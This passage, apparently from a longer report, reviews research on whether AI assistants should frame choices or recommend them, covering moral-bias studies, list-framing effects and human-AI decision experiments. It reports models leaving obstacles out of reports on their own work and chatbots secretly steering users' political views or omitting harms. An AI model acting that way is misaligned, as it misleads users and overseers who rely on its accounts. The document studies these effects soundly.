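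Models also struggle to choose between research proposals when nobody can quickly check which is better. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) collected 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research on which experienced researchers had clear preferences. Claude Fable 5 picked the preferred proposal 60 per cent of the time, compared with an estimated 77 per cent for human researchers. With so few pairs, the model's result is hard to distinguish from the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

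TASTE and TasteVal both test judgement about research, but the models did far better on the one with a clear score. That suggests that before designers let an assistant make a recommendation, they should ask how anyone would find out whether it was right. When there is no clear score, the assistant may not be any better at framing than at recommending, because a model that can't tell which of two proposals is stronger may also misjudge which of their strengths and weaknesses matter.

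### Moral choices

A moral dilemma may have no agreed answer, so researchers can't simply count a model's correct verdicts. They can check whether its verdict stays the same when only an irrelevant detail changes. In *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) found that models had a stronger *omission bias* than people, meaning a preference for doing nothing over acting. They confirmed this in a follow-up study with 490 participants, and also found that every model except GPT-4o tended to answer "no", a tendency people didn't show.

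The second bias can reverse a recommendation. If a hospital chair asks "Should we close the ward?", a model that leans towards "no" favours keeping it open. If the chair asks "Should we keep the ward open?", the same model favours closing it. The facts are the same, so the difference must come from the wording. The chair would see only one of the recommendations and have no reason to suspect a problem. In PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*, Maier warns against relying uncritically on models' advice, because it can seem compelling on the surface.

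In *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, Oh and Demberg (2025) found that models' answers were highly sensitive to changes as minor as relabelling "Case 1" and "Case 2" as "(A)" and "(B)". They argue that this undermines earlier claims about how closely models' moral judgements match people's. The finding also weakens any claim that a single reply reveals what a model "really" prefers.

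The advice can also depend on the choice of model. Xu, Zhu and Yan ran 50,400 trials that tested nine models on ethical dilemmas about people with different protected attributes, which are characteristics such as sex or race covered by discrimination law. All nine were biased, but their preferences varied with the type of model and the dilemma. Two hospitals facing the same decision could therefore receive different advice because they use different models.

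The experiments by Cheung and colleagues and by Oh and Demberg date from 2025 or earlier, and newer models may be more consistent. If the problem persists, designers have a strong reason not to let an assistant recommend an option in a moral dilemma. But a biased model could also produce a biased framing. One biased towards inaction might list five reasons for keeping the ward and two for closing it. Framing removes the direct effect of a bias towards answering "no", since the assistant doesn't answer yes or no, but it may not remove the effects of other biases.

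*MoReBench* (2025) tries to measure the quality of moral reasoning separately from its conclusion. Fifty-three experts, most with doctorates, wrote 23,018 criteria for 1,000 dilemmas. In one dilemma, a friend has cooked an unappealing meal out of kindness and the user asks whether to eat it anyway. In others, the AI itself has to act, as when a research agent could bend reporting rules to get scarce medicine to sick children. Nearly 40 per cent of the criteria concern whether the model identifies the relevant considerations and assumptions, which is a large part of framing. Others cover how well the model weighs those considerations and whether it explains the available actions and their consequences. The criteria are weighted, and a few weights are negative, so a model loses marks for harmful advice.

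To check that the criteria didn't favour one side, the researchers had experts write high-quality arguments for opposite conclusions in 30 of the dilemmas. The two sets of arguments scored 0.53 and 0.55, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The result is useful for testing assistants that give no verdict, because it shows that people can agree on much of what a good framing should contain while disagreeing about what to do.

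Longer responses have more chances to meet each criterion, so *MoReBench* also reports a score corrected for length. The correction halves a model's score if its responses average 2,000 characters instead of 1,000. This discourages padding, but it can also penalise a model for including a consideration the user needed to know about.

The leading models of 2025 still had considerable room for improvement. Larger models were not reliably better, and scores in mathematics, programming and science didn't predict which models would reason well about morality. Models also tended to favour some moral theories, including utilitarianism, which judges an action by how much happiness it produces, and Kantian ethics, which emphasises duties. An assistant that favours either theory might give the board a thorough account of the considerations that theory recognises and say little about the rest.

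*MoReBench* doesn't compare framing with recommending, since it has no correct verdicts to count. Some of its criteria also reward practical recommendations, so an assistant that only framed the choice would lose marks. The main results are scores for the reasoning a model produces before it replies, which a user may never see. An AI judge did the grading, as with HypoArena.

### How the premise fares for different decisions

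For forecasts and other questions whose answers soon become known, there is little evidence that AI models are more accurate at framing than at recommending. The best models answer these questions well, and anyone can track how often they are right. An assistant might still do better to withhold its recommendation, but the reason would have to be how people use advice, because the recommendations are reliable enough to be useful.

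In diagnosis, the answer depends on how difficult the case is and how well the doctor can choose from a list. When the model nearly always ranks the right condition first, few doctors could do better by choosing from its alternatives. A list is more useful when it includes the right condition but ranks it too low. A designer could measure how often this happens by recording the model's first answer and full list for the same patients, then counting how many of the conditions missed by the first answer would have changed the treatment.

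Open-ended investigations are harder to judge. Models can produce sets of hypotheses that experts and AI judges rate highly, but the hypotheses may be false and the sets may leave out something important. The claim that models are more accurate at framing than at recommending is unproven for this kind of work until someone follows such cases to their outcome and also records the models' verdicts.

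The evidence that AI models are more accurate at framing than at recommending is strongest for moral choices, but mostly because the models' verdicts are unreliable. There is much less evidence that their framings are good. An assistant that changes its recommendation when the user rewords the question shouldn't make one, even if the considerations it lists are good.

Many decisions combine several of these. The board might reasonably use the assistant's estimate of the chance of filling the midwife posts. It could also start from the assistant's list of options and ask someone who has run a small ward what is missing. But it would have little reason to give weight to any opinion the assistant offered on whether short journeys matter more than well-practised staff.

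## How a list of options steers the person who reads it

The argument's third premise is that people catch errors in a framing more easily than errors in a recommendation. This is plausible for false statements, such as a wrong travel time, but much less plausible for omissions. In experiments, people barely react when a list leaves out major possibilities, and how a list divides the possibilities can change their judgements even when every item is true.

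### Missing branches

The best-known evidence comes from *Fault trees* (Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, 1978), which used a diagram that sorted the reasons a car might not start into six named branches, such as the battery and the fuel system, and a seventh for all other problems. One group saw the full diagram, while two others saw versions that lacked three of the named branches. Participants imagined 100 cases of a car failing to start and estimated how many belonged to each branch. The table gives the average estimates of people who were not mechanics.

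| Branch | Full tree | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battery charge | 26 | 43 | Removed |
| Starting system | 20 | Removed | 36 |
| Ignition system | 14 | Removed | 34 |
| Fuel system | 19 | 31 | Removed |
| Other engine problems | 8 | 12 | Removed |
| Mischief or vandalism | 5 | Removed | 7 |
| All other problems | 8 | 14 | 23 |

The last branch should have included all the cases from the missing branches. Judging by the group that saw the full tree, that would have been 47 breakdowns in 100 in version A and 61 in version B. Participants instead assigned most of those cases to the other branches they could see, and so attributed 43 breakdowns in 100 to the battery rather than 26.

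Professional mechanics did better, but according to Heuer's *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, their estimate for other problems still rose only half as much as it should have. *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* similarly reports that people who knew more about the subject were less biased but still didn't fully adjust for what the tree left out. A chair who has never heard of midwife-led units would therefore struggle to notice that a list omits them.

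None of these participants received a recommendation, so the experiments can't show that omissions are harder to notice in a list of options than in a recommendation. A board that reads only "close the ward" has no list to check, and could overlook the midwife-led unit just as easily. Estimating how often each fault occurs is also a different task from looking for missing options, and a board that could lose a real ward may look harder. But people made little use of the tree's branch for everything else, and an assistant's list may not even include one.

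### Splitting a possibility makes it look likelier

Fischhoff and colleagues also varied how much detail the tree contained. Adding detail to the whole tree or to some of its branches made little difference, but splitting one branch into two made the cause it represented seem more important.

Tversky and Koehler (1994), in *Support Theory*, offered an explanation. They proposed that people judge descriptions of events rather than the events themselves. Each description has some degree of support, *s*, which reflects how strong the evidence for it seems. The judged probability of A rather than B is then

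P(A rather than B) = *s*(A) ÷ (*s*(A) + *s*(B)).

Under the *unpacking effect*, an event tends to seem more likely when its description names its parts, and less likely when the description of the alternative does so. In one of Tversky and Koehler's experiments, students put the chance that a death had a natural cause at 58 per cent. When others judged heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately, their answers added up to 73 per cent. The intelligence analysts showed the same pattern when they gave the four Zuma tribes probabilities that added up to far more than 100 per cent.

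Rottenstreich and Tversky (1997), in *Unpacking, Repacking, and Anchoring*, refined the theory to cover people who read a list of parts but make only one judgement about the whole. If A consists of A₁ and A₂, then

*s*(A) ≤ *s*(A₁ or A₂) ≤ *s*(A₁) + *s*(A₂).

On this account, "a haemorrhage, an obstructed birth or any other emergency" can seem more likely than "an emergency", even though the two phrases cover the same events. The effect is smaller when people judge the whole list at once than when they judge each part separately. Readers of a framing often do the former, because the assistant names the parts and the reader forms an overall impression.

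Unpacking a broad possibility into specific ones may remind people of some they had forgotten, which is one of the main reasons to want a choice framed. It may also make possibilities they already had in mind more prominent than the evidence justifies. A reader can't easily tell which has happened.

A related bias, *partition dependence*, affects how people divide probability among the items on a list. Fox and Clemen (2005), in *Subjective probability assessment in decision analysis*, found that people's estimates drift towards equal shares for whatever categories they see. Fox and Clemen suggest that people start by giving every category the same probability and then adjust too little for what they know. This could explain the fault-tree results. With seven branches, equal shares would give "all other problems" and any three named branches a combined 57 per cent. Without those three, "all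 other problems" is one of four branches, and its equal share is only 25 per cent.

In Fox and Clemen's studies, knowing more about the subject reduced the bias, but even leading experts in decision analysis were prone to it. Letting people give a range instead of a single figure doesn't remove it either. In *Partition priming in judgments of imprecise probabilities*, participants gave a lower and an upper probability, and their answers still depended on the number of categories.

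### Two fair lists that lead to different choices

Suppose the board's recruitment record suggests a 60 per cent chance of filling all three midwife posts within a year. The board thinks closing a ward it could have staffed would be as bad as keeping one it can't staff, so it will keep the ward if it judges that chance to be above 50 per cent.

*Interior Additivity and Subjective Probability Assessment of Continuous Variables* models a judged probability as a mixture of what the evidence supports and a prior belief that every outcome is equally likely. A simple version is

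judged probability = (1 − *w*) × belief + *w* × equal share,

where *w* is the strength of the pull towards equal shares. If *w* is 0.4, a figure invented for this example, the board's belief contributes 0.6 × 60, or 36 percentage points. The rest depends on how the assistant lists the outcomes.

| Outcomes listed | Equal share for filling all three | Judged chance of filling all three | Choice |
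|---|---|---|---|
| All three posts filled; not all filled | 50% | 36 + 20 = 56% | Keep the ward |
| Three posts filled; two filled; one filled; none filled | 25% | 36 + 10 = 46% | Close or convert it |

Both lists cover every outcome, and neither contains a false statement or a loaded word. If the assistant instead split success into filling the posts with local midwives and filling them with recruits from elsewhere, readers would judge the chance of success to be about 63 per cent. All three lists might pass the working test for hidden recommendations, in which readers guess which option the assistant favours, because none of them expresses a preference.

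The longer list sometimes distorts the estimate less. If the board's record suggested a 30 per cent chance, the two-outcome list would lead it to say 38 per cent and the four-outcome list 28 per cent, which is closer. So a designer can't remove the bias by always using the same number of categories.

The model can be used to check how strongly a list pulls the board's answers. In the example, moving from two outcomes to four lowers the equal share by 25 points and the judged chance by 10, so *w* is 10 ÷ 25, or 0.4. Removing the pull recovers the board's belief of 60 per cent. *Interior Additivity* proposes a correction based on its own version of the model, and reports preliminary evidence that it works. Real answers would be noisier than these, and a board that had already seen one list might carry its first answer over to the second. But if two groups of board members gave very different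 answers to the two lists, the assistant could at least warn the board not to rely on either figure.

### What AI models leave out

Asking a second AI model the same question can catch an omission, but this works less well if different models tend to produce the same ideas. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave 25 models 100 open-ended requests from real chatbot conversations, such as one for a motto, and repeated each request 50 times per model. They compared the responses using embeddings, which represent texts as lists of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings score close to 1. The average similarity between responses from different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82, depending on the pair.

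Those scores are less alarming than they sound. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) points out that Jiang and colleagues compared them with scores for responses to unrelated requests, and such responses have almost nothing in common. Responses to the same request that express different ideas typically score 0.70 to 0.72, so two models could score 0.71 while offering quite different suggestions. The original study's pairs still scored above 0.8 two to three times as often as pairs with different ideas, so some excess similarity remained. But the original study collected no human responses, so it can't show whether two human advisers would differ more than two models do.

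The re-evaluation also contains a result that favours lists over single answers. Schaeffer and colleagues collected 750 responses from 15 models to a request for a metaphor about time, and used another model to label what each response compared time to. A river appeared in 80.5 per cent of the responses. Of the 37 comparisons found, 26 occurred only in responses that offered several metaphors. An assistant that lists several options may therefore mention ideas it would almost never give as its one answer. This is only suggestive, because five of the 15 models produced most of the responses with several metaphors, and a metaphor is very different from an option for a maternity ward. Schaeffer and colleagues also found that changing the prompt reliably made responses more varied, so designers may be able to get a wider range of ideas without retraining a model.

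Models can also leave out things they have found. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reported that in two tests the new models failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file, more often than the earlier GPT-6 Astra did. OpenAI found that extra instructions in Codex, its coding agent, substantially reduced these omissions. The new models otherwise performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on the release's safety report.

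The tests covered models' reports on their own work, not how models frame other people's decisions, but the reader would face a similar problem. If an assistant searched for the regional hospital's capacity, couldn't open the file and left capacity out of its reply, the board would see a shorter list with no errors in it.

### Slant that readers don't notice

Omission can also slant a reply. In AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026), one of the researchers behind two studies of political chatbots says that "even arguments built on accurate claims can still mislead by omission". Questions can steer people too. Argyle and colleagues (2025) tested four styles of AI persuasion, and all of them moved people's political attitudes. PsyPost's *Artificial intelligence reveals flaws in major theories of political persuasion* (2026) describes one version of the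 chatbot that, instead of debating people, asked reflective questions meant to help them convince themselves. Every version used the same facts and claims, and attitudes shifted by about 2.5 to 4 percentage points on average. A list of cruxes consists of questions, so it isn't neutral just because it states no opinion.

These participants had conversations about the topic the researchers wanted to influence. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested persuasion in more ordinary use. They built a general-purpose chatbot, and 3,160 registered voters from three US states used it for four weeks before the experiment began. For the next eight weeks, they secretly instructed one group's chatbot to argue against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular, unconditional payment to everyone. The chatbot was told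 to do this at most once per conversation, in a sentence or two, and only when the topic came up naturally. The other participants used an unmodified chatbot, and some of them then had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion on a proposal to pay every adult $1,500 a month by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, compared with 21 points for the single open conversation. The 1-point estimate is compatible with no effect, although a more sensitive measure that combined three questions showed a very small shift.

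This is reassuring about chatbots that slip political opinions into conversations about something else, but less so about slanted framings, because the effect was weak partly because few people saw much of the covert argument. The chatbot raised basic income in only about 3.4 per cent of the group's conversations, and 40 per cent of the group never encountered it. When it came up, the sentences that named it typically ran to 54 words, compared with 212 in the open conversation. A board that asks for a framing, by contrast, will read a detailed reply about the decision it is about to make.

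Exposure doesn't fully explain the difference. Velez and colleagues estimate that even among people who received the covert arguments, the effect was only about a fifth of that of the open conversation. Participants were also far more likely to say that the open chatbot was trying to persuade them, yet it changed their minds much more. That is a difficulty for the third premise, which assumes that an error does less harm once people can see it. People can recognise that an adviser wants to persuade them without knowing what is wrong with its argument.

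An earlier test on the same chatbot comes closer to a slanted framing. Velez and colleagues paid 4,423 participants to discuss social media with one of two versions, assigned at random. One version gave a balanced account of social media's effects on mental health without an overall verdict, much as a framing would. The other argued for the benefits and didn't volunteer any harms. People who used the one-sided version ended up 0.17 standard deviations (a measure of how much people's answers vary) more favourable to social media, about five times the effect of the eight weeks of covert argument. The effect fell to 0.10 after three weeks and to 0.03 after nine, which was too small to distinguish from zero.

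The shift was mainly in beliefs about harms, which the one-sided version avoided. Agreement that using social media too much harms young people's mental health fell by 0.18 standard deviations, while agreement that social media helps people stay connected hardly changed. Omission may not be the only cause, because this version also steered users back to the benefits if they mentioned a harm. Velez and colleagues did not preregister the test, and they compared the two versions only with each other. Still, the result suggests that an assistant that described the benefits of closing the ward but left out the risks could change what a board believes about those risks, and the board might vote long before the effect faded.

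### People also miss things without help

The evidence so far counts against trusting a list to be complete, but people may do worse without one. In *Generating Objectives*, Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2008) asked people to write down what mattered to them in a decision, such as good pay or interesting work, then showed them a longer list and asked which of its items also mattered. People had left out nearly half of the objectives they later called relevant, and they rated the missing ones almost as important as those they had thought of themselves.

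The participants recognised these objectives as soon as they saw them, which helps to explain why lists are useful and why their gaps are hard to spot. People can judge a listed item just by recognising it, but to notice a missing one they have to think of it themselves, and they often don't.

An incomplete list can therefore still be an improvement. Suppose ten considerations matter to the ward decision and the board would think of five by itself. If the assistant lists seven and the board adopts that list, it considers two more than it would have alone. If the assistant lists four and the board stops there, it considers one fewer. The board does best if it writes its own list before reading the assistant's. In the seven-item case, it would then have between seven and ten considerations, depending on how much the lists overlap. If it reads the assistant's list first, the fault-tree results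 suggest that it may add very little.

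## Laboratory experiments that remove the AI's recommendation

The argument's fourth premise is that people given only a framing follow less bad advice without losing the benefit of good advice. Experiments with members of the public support the first claim better than the second. Removing the recommendation usually protects people from bad advice but also deprives them of some of the benefit of good advice, so the better design depends largely on how often the AI is wrong.

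Most of these experiments test Miller's hypothesis-driven support, which shows evidence for and against each possible answer. The questions have right answers and the software lists every option, so the experiments can't show how people cope when an option is missing or when two things they value conflict.

### House prices

Le, Miller and colleagues ran one of the first controlled comparisons of hypothesis-driven support with ordinary recommendations. They asked 302 people to judge whether houses in Ames, Iowa, had a low, medium or high price. Everyone saw six features of each house, such as its age and location, and spread 100 points across the three price bands to show how likely each seemed. One group also saw the AI's prediction with the evidence for and against it. Another group saw the same evidence without the prediction, so they didn't know which band the evidence was about. The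 third group saw evidence for and against all three bands, also without a prediction.

The software gave each feature a weight,

weight of evidence = log [P(feature given this band) ÷ P(feature given the other bands)].

A positive weight supports the band, a negative weight counts against it, and a feature equally common in the other bands has a weight of zero. Both supporting and contrary evidence therefore count, whereas ACH counts only contrary evidence.

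| Measure | Prediction and its evidence | Same evidence, prediction hidden | Evidence on all three bands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.27 |
| Agreed with the AI when it was wrong | 74% | 54% | 53% |
| Disagreed with the AI when it was right | 18% | 41% | 24% |
| Average time for the task | 17.9 minutes | 18.6 minutes | 18.1 minutes |

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the probability a person gives and the actual outcome, counted as 1 or 0, so lower is better. The group that saw evidence on all three bands did better than the other two by a small margin that is unlikely to be due to chance. But a person who rated every answer 50 per cent likely would have scored 0.25, which is better than all three groups.

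Hiding the prediction did not produce the improvement on its own. People who saw one-sided evidence with no label avoided the AI's mistakes just as often, but they also missed far more of its correct answers. In a follow-up experiment, 95 people explained their choices. Those with unlabelled evidence often ignored it and judged the house by its features, while those with evidence on every band used it more.

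Evidence can also mislead people when the AI makes no recommendation. For one expensive house, all the evidence on the medium price band was positive and the evidence against the high band was strong, and every participant who saw this wrongly chose medium. When the AI's prediction was wrong, participants chose the same band 53 per cent of the time, compared with the 33 per cent expected by chance. This suggests that the evidence often led people towards the AI's mistake even though they never saw its prediction.

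The test was also unusually favourable to withholding the recommendation, because Le and colleagues chose houses so that the AI was right about only six of the 12. Suppose the rates in the table stayed the same with a better AI, and that everyone who avoided a wrong prediction found the right answer. Showing evidence on all three bands would then raise accuracy by 20.6 percentage points when the AI is wrong and lower it by 6.6 when the AI is right. The two designs would do equally well if the AI were right 76 per cent of the time, which is 20.6 ÷ (20.6 + 6.6). The real break-even point is probably lower, because some people who avoided the AI's wrong answer must have picked the other wrong band.

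### Income estimates

Kornowicz (2024), in *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework*, tested Miller's idea on 375 people in Germany and found no improvement. Participants read 20 facts about each of four people, such as their age and whether they had a degree, and estimated the chance that each one earned more than the median income. They could earn a bonus of up to £6 for accurate estimates. The four people were drawn from a pool of 20, and the AI was right about 15 of that pool.

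| Help | Brier score | Seconds per estimate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.200 | 41 |
| Recommended probability | 0.173 | 41 |
| Evidence for and against | 0.185 | 56 |
| Recommended probability and evidence | 0.201 | 57 |
| Evidence only if the person clicks for it | 0.230 | 52 |

The differences in Brier score could all be due to chance, but the group that had to click to see the evidence, whose setup was closest to Miller's proposal, had the worst average.

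Kornowicz concludes that people engaged with the evidence only superficially. Of the 91 people who could click for evidence, 57 did so in every round. But when Kornowicz asked participants how they had decided, those without AI mentioned about three of the 20 facts on average, and those with any kind of AI help mentioned two or fewer. Kornowicz suggests that the people with AI help had left some of the thinking to the software. If so, people who saw only evidence did this about as much as people who saw a recommendation.

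### Why the two experiments disagree

The AI's accuracy is the most likely reason, because another experiment varied it while keeping the task the same. In *Beyond Recommender*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2024) had 140 people sort short news items into business, entertainment or politics, which people do correctly about 80 per cent of the time without help. Participants answered, saw the AI's help and could then change their answer. The AI was right 90 per cent of the time for some participants and 65 per cent for others, and they knew which they had. The AI either recommended a category, highlighted words for and against every category, or argued against whatever the person had chosen.

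With the better AI, people were more accurate when it recommended a category than when it only showed evidence. With the weaker AI, people who saw only evidence followed fewer wrong predictions and were more accurate on average, though the difference in accuracy could be due to chance. The evidence display marked the two most likely categories, so it was partly a shortlist.

Across the experiments, evidence alone did better than a recommendation when the AI was 50 per cent accurate, perhaps better at 65 per cent, no better at 75 and worse at 90. This pattern fits the trade-off between avoiding bad advice and losing good advice, but it is only suggestive because the experiments used different tasks and measures.

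Other differences may have contributed. Le and colleagues displayed the evidence automatically, and their participants had six features to consider rather than 20. Their participants also had three practice houses and 12 real ones, while Kornowicz's made only four estimates. Kornowicz planned the sample to detect a medium-sized difference, so the experiment could easily have missed an improvement as small as the one with house prices. Le and colleagues had no group without AI, so their experiment can't show whether any of the three displays was better than no help at all.

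### Equal accuracy with different errors

Two designs can lead to the same number of mistakes but different kinds. Suppose two investigators check the same 100 photographs, half of which show a suspect. The strict investigator identifies the suspect in 30 of the 50 photographs that show them and in five of the 50 that don't. The lenient one identifies the suspect in 45 of the photographs that show them and in 20 of those that don't. Each makes 25 mistakes, but 20 of the strict investigator's are missed suspects, while 20 of the lenient one's are false identifications.

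Signal detection theory separates how well people tell true cases from false ones (*sensitivity*) from how much evidence they require before saying yes (the *evidence threshold*). It uses the hit rate *H*, which is the share of true cases where the person says yes, and the false alarm rate *F*, the share of false cases where they say yes. Sensitivity *d′* and threshold *c* are

*d′* = Z(*H*) − Z(*F*)

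*c* = −½[Z(*H*) + Z(*F*)].

Z converts a rate into a position on the standard bell curve, so that 50 per cent becomes 0, 84 per cent becomes about 1 and 16 per cent becomes about −1. A positive *c* means the person leans towards no, and a negative *c* towards yes.

| | Strict investigator | Lenient investigator |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate *H* | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| False alarm rate *F* | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| Z(*H*) and Z(*F*) | 0.25 and −1.28 | 1.28 and −0.25 |
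| Sensitivity *d′* | 1.53 | 1.53 |
| Threshold *c* | 0.51 | −0.51 |
| Correct answers | 75 of 100 | 75 of 100 |

In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) used these measures to compare designs. They showed 290 people in the UK sets of 16 words, some chosen to mislead, and asked whether a particular theme was present. Each person judged ten sets with feedback and then ten without. GPT-4 provided the help, which was right 70 per cent of the time. The groups differed in their thresholds but not clearly in their accuracy.

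| Help | Change in *c* compared with no AI |
|---|---|
| Recommendation | −0.19 |
| Recommendation with an explanation | −0.34 |
| Recommendation with tools for exploring alternatives | −0.21 |
| The tools without a recommendation | −0.09 (could be chance) |

People who saw a recommendation therefore needed less evidence before they said a theme was present. Tools for exploring other interpretations did not prevent this. Participants who knew more about this kind of puzzle were better at telling true themes from false ones, but they did not differ in how much evidence they needed. Benk and Miller conclude that expertise doesn't protect people from this lowering of the threshold, though they tested laypeople rather than professionals.

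The result is strongest for recommendations with explanations. Given the uncertainty in each figure, the difference between −0.19 for a bare recommendation and −0.09 for the tools alone could be due to chance, but the difference between −0.34 for a recommendation with an explanation and −0.09 is too large for that. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* reports findings in the same direction.

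In that 2026 study, people relied on an AI's predictions more when an explanation came with them. Much of the increase came when the prediction was wrong, and accuracy did not meaningfully change.

A lower threshold isn't always worse. The baseline in Benk and Miller's analysis was 1.16, so people were very reluctant to say that a theme was present, and recommendations only made them less reluctant. If sensitivity was 1, a figure invented for illustration, lowering *c* from 1.16 to 0.97 would raise the hit rate from about 25 to 32 per cent and the false alarm rate from about 5 to 7 per cent. If half the themes were real, that would slightly improve accuracy. Whether the change is good depends on which mistake is worse. If the hospital board thought closing the ward by mistake was much worse than keeping it open too long, it would want strong evidence for closure. An assistant that lowered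 that requirement could do harm even if the board was right just as often.

### Commenting on the user's own plan

An assistant can also wait for the user's proposal and then comment on it. *AI, Help Me Think—but for Myself* (Reicherts, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared this approach with recommending on a simulated investment site with 31 funds. The 21 participants, most of them experienced investors, built a portfolio for a fictional cautious 40-year-old. Each used one assistant that recommended funds to buy or sell and another that asked for a written plan and inserted comments on matters such as risk and overlap between funds.

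Both assistants led to more diversified portfolios. Participants added an average of 3.0 countries after receiving comments and 2.3 after receiving recommendations, but recommendations improved the balance across industries slightly more. These differences are only suggestive because the study had so few participants and no tests of statistical significance.

With recommendations, 86 per cent of participants felt confident in their decision, but 43 per cent were satisfied once they saw how the portfolio had performed. With comments, both figures were 67 per cent. Reicherts and colleagues suggest that the drop from 86 to 43 per cent may be a sign of overreliance. But they had invented the price movements, so satisfaction may reflect those movements as much as the quality of the decisions.

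Eleven participants preferred the recommendations and ten the comments. Some who preferred the comments felt more in control, while other participants found them too vague to act on. Comments seemed to help most when people were still making up their minds. Participants who had already worked out a detailed plan tended to defend it, and one admitted looking for sentences that confirmed the strategy. This complicates the advice that a board should write its own list before reading the assistant's. A list of considerations is probably safe, but a finished plan may make the board less willing to hear criticism of it.

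### Withholding advice on some questions

Some AI advisers recommend an option on most questions and abstain on the rest. Their abstentions show how people react when an expected recommendation doesn't come, although abstaining isn't the same as framing a choice. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which 455 people made eight personal finance decisions, such as choosing a credit card. Participants answered, saw the AI's response and could then change their answer. One group always received advice. For the other group, the AI replied "No advice available" on two randomly chosen decisions. The researchers had told this second group that the AI gave advice when its input was likely to be useful.

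Both groups received advice on the last two decisions. Among people who rated their own financial skills highly, 53 per cent switched to the recommended option if the AI had sometimes abstained, compared with 38 per cent if it had always advised. Among everyone else, 68 per cent switched if the AI had sometimes abstained and 73 per cent if it had always advised, a difference that could be due to chance. The self-rated experts also reported about a fifth less mental burden when the AI sometimes abstained, with no change among the others.

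The AI's abstentions seem to have kept self-rated experts from becoming less willing to accept its advice, rather than made them more willing. When their first answer was poor, acceptance fell from 57 per cent early on to 41 per cent later among those who always received advice, and rose from 61 to 67 per cent among those whose AI sometimes abstained. These figures come from a small part of the sample.

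The advice was always sound, so the experiment can't show whether people who accept more of it would also accept more bad advice. It does suggest a combined design in which an assistant recommends an answer to some questions and only frames others. But the people who are least confident in their own skills, who may most need the recommendations, might then trust them less.

### Delaying the advice

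Delaying a recommendation gives people a chance to form their own view first. In *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026) ran three experiments, with 80, 77 and 86 people, who judged whether two photographs showed the same person with help from an AI that was right 92.5 per cent of the time. None of the delayed designs clearly improved overall accuracy compared with showing everything at once. Kokje and colleagues conclude that delay can reduce overreliance while increasing underreliance.

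That trade-off was clearest when people had to ask for the advice. They asked for only 27 per cent of the pairs, usually, it seems, because they were unsure, and then tended to follow it. Compared with people who always saw the advice, they made more mistakes when the AI was right and slightly fewer when it was wrong, though the second difference could be due to chance. In another experiment everyone saw the AI's answer but had to ask for a score showing how similar the faces were. People who asked for the score followed the AI less, even when it was right, perhaps because they asked when they already doubted its answer.

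People who saw the AI's advice only if it contradicted their first answer changed that answer 59 per cent of the time when the AI was right and 16 per cent when it was wrong. They could often tell good corrections from bad ones, but they still rejected about four in ten good corrections.

| Mistakes per 100 decisions | Advice shown from the start | Advice shown only after a disagreement |
|---|---|---|
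| Rejected correct advice | 5.6 | 4.0 |
| Accepted wrong advice | 2.1 | 0.9 |
| Made the same mistake as the AI, so saw no advice | Not applicable | 1.9 |
| Total | 7.7 | 6.8 |

Here both kinds of misplaced reliance fell as a share of all decisions, which is better than the general conclusion suggests. But when the person and the AI made the same mistake, nothing prompted the person to look again (third row). When those cases are included, people agreed with a wrong prediction more often than if they had seen the advice from the start (2.8 times in 100 rather than 2.1). The difference between the totals could be due to chance.

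### Do people think harder without a recommendation?

The evidence is mixed on whether withholding a recommendation helps because people then have to think for themselves, and the time they take is a poor guide to whether they do. In Benk and Miller's experiment, people who explored the evidence without a recommendation took 48.5 seconds per decision, compared with 28.9 for those who saw only a recommendation, but they were no more accurate overall. Kornowicz's participants took about as long with evidence alone as with evidence and a recommendation, so the extra time was probably spent reading. In the house-price experiment, the group that did best took no longer than the others. The investors spent 17 minutes with the assistant that commented and nine with the one that recommended, but eight of those 17 minutes were spent writing their plans.

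Reported effort doesn't settle the question either. Kornowicz found no clear difference in mental load between any of the groups. The investors rated the commenting assistant as slightly more demanding, at 57 out of 100 versus 53. In the news-sorting experiment, when the AI was accurate, people found the design that argued against their answer the most demanding, rather than the one that showed evidence on every category.

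Learning provides better evidence, because people are unlikely to remember information they ignored. In *Do People Engage Cognitively with AI?*, Gajos and Mamykina (2022) asked people which of two meals contained more of a nutrient, such as fat or fibre. Each nutritional fact came up in three questions: one to test what people already knew, one with the AI's help, and one to test what they had learned.

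In separate experiments, people who saw a recommendation and an explanation made better decisions, but learned no more than people who were only told whether their answers were right. The same happened when they answered before seeing the recommendation and explanation. When people saw only an explanation, for example that avocados are a significant source of fat, they made better decisions and also learned. They achieved 34 per cent of the possible improvement, compared with 14 per cent for questions without an explanation, and the result held in a second group of participants.

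Gajos and Mamykina think people learned because they had to work out what the explanation implied. They did not measure this directly, and the screen also drew more attention to the explanation when there was no recommendation. The AI in their study was always right, and people might learn false facts from one that makes mistakes. Benk and Miller's results offer some further support, since sensitivity improved in every group between the practice and test rounds, and improved most among people who explored the evidence without a recommendation.

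People who said they enjoyed demanding mental work benefited more, achieving 39 per cent of the possible improvement from explanations alone, compared with 26 per cent for the rest. An assistant that withholds its recommendation may therefore teach the most to people who were already the most willing to think a problem through.

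## Experiments with doctors, pilots and other professionals

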